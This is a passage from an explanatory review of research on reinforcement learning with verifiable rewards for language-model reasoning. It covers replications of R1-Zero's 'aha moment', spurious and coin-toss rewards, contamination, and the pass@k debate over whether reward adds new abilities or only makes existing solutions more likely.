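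Their headline comparison makes the shifts look worse than they are. For the smallest model, responses with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time, against 16.4% for the rest. But most of the shifts occurred on the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14% and 33%. Some of that gap arises because models change course more often on problems they find hard. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared responses to the same problem, accuracy was about 8 points lower in those with a shift. The negative result therefore holds, but the effect is smaller. It also comes from short runs that raised mathematics accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, far less than R1-Zero gained. The researchers tested R1 as well, but it answered only about half of the mathematics problems correctly in their set-up, compared with 97% in DeepSeek's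 test on the same set, so their figures for R1 are probably a poor guide to how it normally works.

Corrections may fail because finding a better idea and using it are separate steps. *AhaPro* (2026) tracks the candidate answers and evidence in a model's reasoning as it works on rebus puzzles, where pictures stand for words. Models sometimes produced the correct answer partway through but did not adopt it.

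### Repeating the experiment on ten base models

Many groups have tried to reproduce R1-Zero on a smaller scale. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews these attempts and reports that most groups saw self-reflection after training. One group had already found it in the model before training, and another group's model learned to correct itself without adopting the "wait, wait" tone.

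Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest replication, *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They applied GRPO to ten base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each run used about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems, 8 rollouts per problem, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They left out the format reward because it could make weaker models collapse, and they gave those models easier problems and simpler prompts.

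Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o rather than word counts to identify four behaviours in the responses, including verification (checking a result) and backtracking (abandoning an approach after finding an error). In DeepSeek-Math-7B, the behaviours GPT-4o identified became much more common during training, although words such as "wait" and "recheck" stayed rare. Word counts can therefore miss real checking as well as exaggerate it.

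Average scores on six mathematics tests rose for all ten models, and responses became longer for nine. Changes in checking varied much more:

| Base model | Average score, before → after | Response length | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | Rose | From almost none to about half of responses |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | Rose from about 300 to over 1,200 tokens | Rose three- to fourfold |
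| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | Rose | Rose three- to fourfold |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | Rose | Rose noticeably |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | Rose slowly | Common from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | Rose slowly | Common from the start, little change |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | Rose, with incoherent text | Stayed rare |

The first three rows are the best support for DeepSeek's account. Accuracy, response length and checking rose together in models from three different families, without any demonstrations. In one example of full self-correction, the trained Mistral-Small-24B substituted its solution back into the original expression, found that it failed, tried another possibility and got the right answer. But the percentages count all responses that contain a check, whether or not the check found an error.

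The other rows show that the three measures don't always rise together. The larger Qwen models gained about 15 points with hardly any change in how often they checked, so they must have improved in some other way. Mistral-7B's longer responses included mixed-language gibberish that ran until it hit the length limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is not in the table, gained 22 points without writing longer responses, perhaps because it can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time. Accuracy can therefore improve without longer responses, and longer responses don't necessarily mean better reasoning.

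Some of the gains probably have little to do with reasoning. Base models often fail to stop after answering and run on into irrelevant text, so a model can raise its score just by learning to stop. Zeng and colleagues also used greedy decoding for the base models on most tests but random sampling for the trained ones. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 39.7% to 79.2% on grade-school problems but stayed at 0.2% on AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The smaller models improved, but none came close to R1-Zero's rise on competition problems.

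### Frontier results as evidence

As of late 2026, the strongest reasoning models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These successes are evidence that language models can reach correct and difficult results by reasoning.

A frontier model's performance depends not only on reward but also on its base model, the examples it learned from, the computing power it uses for each answer, and any tools or human guidance. Companies rarely publish enough to show how much each of these contributed. Marjanović and colleagues noted in 2025 that outsiders did not know how OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 or Google's Gemini 2.5 had been built, and that even DeepSeek had kept its training data private.

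A model's final score doesn't show how much each stage of training contributed. If DeepSeek had published only R1's 79.8% on AIME, nobody outside the company would know that the cold-start examples had lowered the score by 19 points, that reinforcement learning had then raised it by 15, or that a second round of supervised training had added 4 more. Measuring the effect of reward requires testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts and the same length limit. Comparisons of roughly this kind have been published for R1-Zero and the SimpleRL-Zoo models, all of which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

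## What the starting model must already contain

Reward can't reinforce a behaviour that the model never produces, so the same training may work well on one base model and badly on another. Checking became more common in some SimpleRL-Zoo models than in others, which suggests this, but those runs also differed in prompts and problem difficulty. A cleaner test is to train two models in exactly the same way.

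### Two models and one number game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares how two models learn Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires search but little mathematical knowledge, so a model gains less from having read more mathematics. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B with PPO for 250 steps, sampling four rollouts per question. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

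To look for a reason, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to identify four behaviours in the responses. Two were verification and backtracking, which the SimpleRL-Zoo study also counted. The others were *subgoal setting* (breaking the problem into smaller steps) and *backward chaining* (working from the target back towards the given numbers).

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. As Qwen improved during training, it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama still rarely showed any of the four. Llama-3.1-70B, more than 20 times as large, used the behaviours more overall than the smaller Llama but still seldom backtracked.

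The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the behaviours mattered. Gandhi and colleagues therefore added these behaviours to Llama. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours and trained Llama on those solutions, a step they call "priming". They then ran the same reinforcement learning. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and the other two less common.

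Two control sets contained no reasoning. One left the chain of thought empty, and the other filled it to the usual length with placeholder tokens. Llama reached only about 30–35% after priming with either set, roughly the same as without priming, so longer responses did not help by themselves. The empty examples harmed Qwen, which stopped showing the behaviours it had started with.

In the most surprising test, Llama was first trained on solutions that showed the right behaviours but ended in wrong answers. It did just as well as it did after training on correct solutions. Correctness still mattered, because the reward in the next stage depended on correct answers. The examples gave Llama a way of searching, which the reward could then select for.

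All of this priming text was about Countdown itself, which is a rather direct form of help. So the researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, filtered to contain more of the four behaviours. Llama then improved in much the same way as Qwen. Ordinary mathematical writing can therefore supply the habits, which fits DeepSeek's guess about why its base model responded so well to reward.

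These experiments are good evidence that the behaviours were what Llama lacked on this task. Gandhi and colleagues call them necessary, which is harder to accept. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Mistral-Small-24B began checking its work without priming, and the larger Qwen models improved without checking more often. A run of 250 steps on one game may be too short for a rare behaviour to become common in a 3-billion-parameter model.

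### Reflection before any reward

The DeepSeek paper describes R1-Zero's reflection as developing during reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked this by giving R1-Zero's starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, using the R1-Zero template. They then looked for self-reflection in its responses with a keyword search and a language model.

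A fair number of the base model's responses already contained self-reflection. One included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and another introduced an idea with "Aha!" Without a template, the model was also the least likely of the six tested to answer a question rather than continue the text. This suggests that it had little or no training as an assistant and had learned these phrases from its pretraining text. Nearly all the other base models, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families, also produced self-reflection.

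So reward did not create the "aha moment", but it did make R1-Zero reflect more often than its base model on the same questions. Liu and colleagues found, however, that R1-Zero's responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. They also sampled eight answers per question from each base model, and every model produced some correct answers, the minimum reinforcement learning needs to get started.

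Another of their results affects nearly every experiment on Qwen. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, on the 500-problem test MATH-500 and varied only the text around the question:

| Text around the question | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero template | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 50.6% |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% |
| None | 69.0% |

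Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained the model on questions followed directly by their answers, which would make a bare question its most familiar kind of prompt. If so, this "base model" has already had something close to instruction training. A researcher who measures improvement from 50.6% may credit training with up to 18 points that could have been gained by dropping the template.

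### How much exposure is enough

Outsiders can't look up what data Qwen or Llama was pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. A program built each problem from a graph of linked quantities, so every correct step was known. The number of operations set the difficulty, and the same graph could be written as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A solution counted as correct only if all its steps and its final answer were right, which excludes lucky guesses.

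One experiment varied how much of a model's pretraining text used a second story setting. In pretraining, the model saw the first setting in problems with 2 to 20 operations, but the second only in problems with two. Every version then received the same reinforcement learning, split evenly between the settings, on problems with up to 20 operations. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the model failed to transfer its skills to it. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining therefore had to include some easy problems in the second setting, but no hard ones. The 1% threshold comes from a tiny model and one type of problem, so it is weak evidence of what a large model would need.

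The difficulty of the training questions also mattered. After pretraining on problems with up to 10 operations, the model could solve some with 11 to 14 when given 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range improved its results even on problems with 15 to 20. Training on much harder problems, which it almost never solved, brought no such gain. Ran-Milo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their arrow puzzle, where learning stalled without some easier cases.

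Zhang and colleagues also tested *mid-training*, a stage that many developers now put between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model still learns to predict text, but from a narrower selection that resembles the later tasks. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Liu and colleagues report something similar for Llama-3.2-3B, which performed better after reinforcement learning when it had first received extra pretraining on mathematics.

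### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much the reward contributes by making it progressively worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under each rule for giving a rollout a 1 or a 0, changing nothing else. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| A rollout earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
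|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matched the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding the most common answer can help because that answer is often right. Rewarding wrong answers could still reinforce mostly sound reasoning, because the model itself favoured those answers and, Shao and colleagues suggest, many were close to correct. Gains from the coin-toss reward are much harder to explain, because it ignored the response entirely. The researchers varied the chance of a reward from 0.1% to 70%, and the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points each time. Only a chance of zero, which gives every rollout the same reward, produced no change.

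Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, mostly stayed flat or got worse with uninformative rewards, and the two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct ones. The results also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, coin-toss rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the cutoff for the models' training text, correct rewards clearly did better, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

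This is a serious problem because so much of the research relies on Qwen. If a new training method raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 20 points, that result alone doesn't show that the model learned anything from the method's reward, because random rewards can produce the same gain.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its responses. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output, often correctly. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, or roughly half of the gain. The researchers mention reduced repetition as a possible source of the rest.

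They then induced the habit of writing code without training. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Writing code thus helps only a model that is good at it. When trained with correct rewards, Qwen used code more at first, then less as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. This decline suggests that correct rewards taught the model something that random rewards had not.

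The 21.4-point gain looks even less impressive given the effect of the prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that placeholder text unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% with no added text. Training with coin-toss rewards ended at about 70.8%, and training with correct rewards at about 78.5%. Measured from 69.0%, coin-toss rewards added about 2 points and correct rewards nearly 10. These differences are rough because the two teams didn't use identical test settings. Still, most of the coin-toss gain looks like performance that the default prompt had suppressed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve without training.

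### How a coin toss could raise a score

A poor default prompt explains why there was so much room to improve, but not how training with random rewards produced the improvement. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

The first concerns clipping, the part of GRPO that stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by a set proportion. When fair coin tosses decide the rewards, any pattern of rewards is as likely as its opposite, so the pushes up and down should cancel out on average, but clipping upsets that balance. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by only 11% before it reaches 1, so clipping never stops its rise but can stop its fall at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.01 hits the upper limit at just 0.012. The net effect favours whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes Python.

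Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. Over 650 steps, the steady gain and the rise in code both disappeared. But when they repeated the training without clipping using other random seeds, some runs improved a great deal and others got worse. In the revised paper, they present the clipping bias as their explanation. That bias may account for how reliable the gain was, but something else must have caused the improvement in some runs without clipping.

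*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping account. The researchers found that clipping with random rewards makes a model's output more predictable, but that this isn't enough to improve accuracy. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, they also concluded that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal. The researchers saw gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family as well.

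A second explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training text. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had therefore very probably seen many of the problems, and random updates might have made it better at recalling their answers.

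Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested that idea in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) with RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced lasting gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not, according to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Together with the weak results on AIME 2025, this is good evidence that the large gains on MATH-500 exaggerate what random rewards can do. It is weaker evidence that memory is the whole cause, because generated calculations are also a different kind of problem from competition questions. Shao and colleagues also note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in a familiar problem are changed, which takes more than a memorised answer.

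The third explanation is that bad rewards harm strong models less. Random rewards do harm when they reinforce wrong answers or penalise right ones. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that an accurate model gives few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them. This helps to explain why weaker models get worse. It is less clear why a model would improve. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones, an objection that Shao and colleagues raise against a simpler version of the idea.

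More than one of these could be true. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### One model at 37 points in its development

Mao and colleagues avoided some of those differences by comparing a model with earlier versions of itself. The developers of OLMo-2-7B had released many *checkpoints*, or copies of the model saved during training. Mao and colleagues used 25 from pretraining, which covered 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text, and 12 from mid-training, which added up to 50 billion tokens of more selective material. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on generated arithmetic word problems, with correct rewards in four runs and rewards decided by coin toss in eight. They then tested the trained models on 200 other generated problems, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the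 answers.

| Checkpoint | Score before | Correct rewards, average | Coin tosses, average | Coin tosses, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| Early mid-training (5 billion more) | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
| End of mid-training (50 billion more) | 20.5% | 99.4% | 13.8% | 23.5% |

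Mao and colleagues call the model "dormant" while neither correct rewards nor coin-toss rewards help, "receptive" once correct rewards help, and "autodidactic", or self-taught, once coin-toss rewards sometimes help too. They found much the same order in OLMo-3-7B, although the last stage came later. SmolLM2-1.7B became receptive but had not reached the last stage at any checkpoint they tested.

The change from dormant to receptive is the more important one for RLVR, and it doesn't show up in a model's score before reinforcement learning. The checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5%. After training with correct rewards, the first averaged 5.3% and the second 31.1%. There were only four runs of each, but the later checkpoint scored higher in all four pairs. The timing also depended on the task. At 462 billion tokens, training barely improved the model's arithmetic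 but raised its score on looking up invented facts from 3% to about 97%.

"Self-taught" overstates what the model did in the last stage, because it had recently been trained on grade-school mathematics problems much like those in the experiment, as part of the mid-training text. Coin-toss rewards also had erratic effects. At the end of mid-training, they lowered the average score. Across all 96 mid-training runs with coin-toss rewards, the average rose only from 18.5% to 22.2%, while correct rewards raised it to 94.5%.

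### Lucky runs and average runs

The study's main charts highlight the best run, so it is easy to miss how far that run is above the average. At the early mid-training checkpoint, four of the eight coin-toss runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%. Picking the best run requires an answer key, which the coin-toss experiment was supposed to do without. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of eight runs conveys at most three bits of information, but they point out that even one bit can separate an excellent model from a useless one.

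Good results were often temporary as well. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 35 scored at least 50% at some point, but only 15 still did at the end. In a separate experiment, five runs received correct rewards for 50 steps, then rewards decided by coin toss for the remaining 450. Two of them reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but finished at 1.0% and 3.0%. This looks like drift, in which updates that cancel out on average still move the model in any one run, sometimes improving it and sometimes making it worse.

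Some of the untrained checkpoints answer the question and then invent another one, so the scoring program picks up a number from the invented question. In a later experiment, the researchers also scored only the text before the next question. By that rule, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%. Part of its large gain from correct rewards therefore probably came from learning to stop, although its score after training, 82.0%, is still about twice 41.5%. The coin-toss results also depended on answer format. All 15 runs that finished at 50% or more fell below 50% when the program required the answer on its own line in the requested form, and 11 of them fell to zero.

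### The same rollouts for two checkpoints

That later experiment tested whether a stronger model gains more only because its own rollouts are better. Mao and colleagues had the last checkpoint from pretraining and the first from mid-training each generate a set of rollouts. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, with identical coin-toss rewards, in 16 repetitions.

| Rollouts written by | Checkpoint in training | Score before | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
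|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each pair, exactly the same wrong answers were rewarded by accident for both checkpoints, so their number can't explain why the mid-training checkpoint gained more. The quality of the rollouts may still matter, since that checkpoint gained more from its own rollouts than from the other checkpoint's. One run reached 80.0% even though the experiment used no clipping. In an earlier set of 15 coin-toss runs with four rollouts per question, clipping was switched on but never took effect, and five runs gained more than 10 points. Clipping therefore isn't necessary for a large gain in a single run.

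The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only one of the researchers' six planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It showed that, on the pretraining checkpoint's rollouts, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, whether up or down. This is stronger evidence of a larger change than of a larger improvement.

The result changes again under the alternative scoring rule, which ignores invented questions. The mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5% to an average of 38–39%, close to the pretraining checkpoint's starting score of 41.5%. The pretraining checkpoint fell to between 21% and 29%. Coin tosses may have partly restored an ability, or just a way of presenting answers, that early mid-training had disturbed. The researchers had not validated this rule, so neither set of scores is a clean measure of mathematical ability.

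### Training on gibberish

In the last experiment, Mao and colleagues removed the mathematics questions from the training prompts. They took the checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5%, and trained it with coin-toss rewards. In one version, random tokens replaced the question, but the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the other, the whole prompt was random tokens. They ran each version 32 times and tested all the resulting models on real problems.

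With the instruction, the best run reached 68.5% even though this training included no real questions, but the average fell to 17.5%. Half of the runs moved by more than 10 points, 4 up and 12 down. With only random tokens, every run finished between 14.5% and 23.0%, and the average hardly changed. The instruction seems to have brought out the model's habits for mathematics, which the random updates then strengthened or damaged. The two sets of prompts also differed slightly in which tokens they could contain, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the instruction.

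Using real questions did not raise the average result. When coin tosses decided the rewards on ordinary word problems, the best of 32 runs reached 78.0%, but the average was 14.0% and 15 runs ended at 5% or below.

The researchers repeated the gibberish test on two other base models, with eight runs each. With the instruction included, Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 44% to 50.8% on average, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 25.5% to 16.6%. As in the original coin-toss results, Qwen gained and Llama lost on average, but individual runs ranged from 0% to 91.5% for Qwen and from 1% to 64% for Llama. A single Llama run could therefore have shown a gain of 38 points or a fall to almost zero.

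## Whether reward adds abilities or makes existing ones more likely

Random rewards could bring out abilities that Qwen already had. Correct rewards work better and far more reliably, but they too might only make the base model's occasional solutions more common. Alternatively, the trained model might solve problems that its base model could not. Pass@k is one way to tell these apart, because a model that has gained an ability should beat its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

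### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on a large scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). For mathematics they mostly used the SimpleRL-Zoo models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They tested each trained model and its base model on six problem sets, from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2024, with the same prompts and sampling settings. They also tested programming models and a model that answers mathematics questions about pictures.

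With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was the same on programming and picture questions. The DeepSeek researchers had noticed something similar in one model when they introduced GRPO, and *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained with ordinary GRPO still lose their lead by k = 256.

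Training raised the average success rate by moving many problems from occasional success to near-certain success, but it also increased the number that the model never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

A base model might reach some of those answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with success rates above zero but below 5%. On the grade-school set, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after they set aside one unclear case for the base model. This is decent evidence that the base models were not just guessing, though the AIME sample is very small.

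They also measured *perplexity*, which indicates how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Yue and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B and its reward-trained version write 16 responses each to two AIME problems, then measured the perplexity of the responses under the base model. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the tokens higher probabilities, and is 1.25 if every token has a probability of 0.8. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the more typical of the base model's own. The researchers conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already within the base model's range. Two problems are weak evidence for that, and an average over a whole response can hide a few unlikely words that decide the outcome, which is why other researchers have swapped individual tokens between models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*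 (2026) supports Yue and colleagues' view, concluding that RLVR changes which outputs a model favours but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared six, including PPO and GRPO, by subtracting the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On held-out problems from the training collection, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. So even if reward only makes existing solutions more likely, these runs left most of the possible improvement in pass@1 unrealized.

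### How a model loses solutions while its score rises

Training can easily raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one in 40% of attempts and the other in 2%. Its pass@1 is 21%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 more than doubles to 45%, while pass@256 falls to 50%.

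The second problem is vulnerable because the training program rarely sees a correct answer to it. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates how often a group of eight rollouts would contain no success at all. The last column adds what 256 attempts would achieve:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with no success | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 40% |
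| 1% | 92.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 66.3% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 43.0% | Almost 100% |

When every response in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group, but updates from easier questions change the same parameters and can make a rare correct solution rarer, until the model stops sampling it. This loss comes from learning from small samples. Zhou points out that if the algorithm could account for every possible response, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the chance of a correct answer would rise on every problem that had one.

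Zhou's remedy starts with eight attempts by the base model at each training problem. If all eight fail, training keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem instead of applying GRPO. Over three runs with different seeds, this gave higher pass@1 and pass@256 than ordinary GRPO. The method can only protect solutions the base model already has.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, followed individual problems through training, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 256 attempts per problem. Among test problems that the base model solved 65 to 128 times, 83% moved into a higher band of success counts. Among those it solved only one to four times, 61% stayed in that band and 17% dropped to zero. Some of that drop must be luck, since a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 would show no successes in about 37% of repeat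 tests. But these rarely solved problems also gained very little on average, while the easier ones gained a lot.

Models can also lose variety in how they solve a single problem. If a model has two correct methods and uses one three times as often, training rewards that method three times as often, and the model comes to favor it even more. For a question with one right answer, developers want some narrowing. It is a problem when a harder question needs the neglected method, or when a user plans to draw many samples and check them.

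Variety in wording can hide this narrowing. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more options. In one model trained for a long time, the average entropy of the next token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, meaning its wording became less predictable. But the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, meaning its answers were concentrated on fewer options. Raising the temperature did not fully recover the lost solutions. When Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's output was as varied as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

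### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would find the right answer within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time, and a language model can do better by ruling out implausible answers. A high AIME score may therefore reflect a lot of guessing when k, the number of tries, is large.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, base their reply to Yue and colleagues on this problem. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version another group had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers read some of the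 disputed cases themselves.

The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead by the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which were released after the base model's training cutoff. There was little room for a gap on two easier sets, because the base model could reason its way to most answers given enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the model was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

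These results conflict with the hand checks less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues examined only a handful of AIME 2024 problems, which Qwen may have already seen. Wen and colleagues covered far more responses but used a fairly small model as judge. They acknowledge that training may instead have taught the model to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors, though their manual checks make that less likely to be the full explanation.

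Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, because a wrong program rarely passes a whole set of tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the model it was trained from on most editions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, even with many attempts. On similar tests with other models, Yue and colleagues had found that the starting model overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew. Programming results therefore depend on the training recipe, and guessing can't explain all of the disagreement.

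Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why a reward for answers favours sound reasoning. Let p be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. The central assumption is that α is larger than β. In a large group, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β, so the average advantages under GRPO are

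correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Say that 20% of responses reason correctly, that 90% of those get the right answer, and that 10% of the others do too. The advantages come to about +1.46 and −0.36, so training makes correct reasoning more common although the checker never reads it.

The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that sound reasoning becomes more likely on the training problems, which Yue and colleagues also believe. Wen and colleagues say that experiments must settle whether the model can then solve new problems. The theorem's assumption can also fail when a base model has learned something false that happens to produce right answers, because reward will then strengthen it.

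Even when the assumption holds, reward stops improving the model's reasoning early in training. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, after 400 steps the model almost always gave right answers to most of the problems it had mastered. Yet for the median problem, the judge still found reasoning errors in about 30% of the responses with right answers. When every answer in a group is right, reward can't correct the remaining flawed reasoning.

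### Training for longer

Another objection to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not trained for long enough. In the ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project, researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses and kept training it on a wide range of tasks. To keep it exploring, they combined GRPO with looser clipping, a KL penalty and a reference model that they replaced from time to time. They reported that the trained model went beyond the starting model's abilities.

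Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested that claim question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the second version of the ProRL model and its starting model the same number of attempts, in the thousands for most tasks, and recorded which questions each solved at least once. Out of 3,404 questions, the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never did, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics.

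Whether training still helped when the models had many attempts depended on the task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, where a program must colour connected points differently, one attempt succeeded 12% of the time before training and 96% after. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every puzzle. On a task about counting animals' legs, training raised one-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and the trained model 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version of the ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested.

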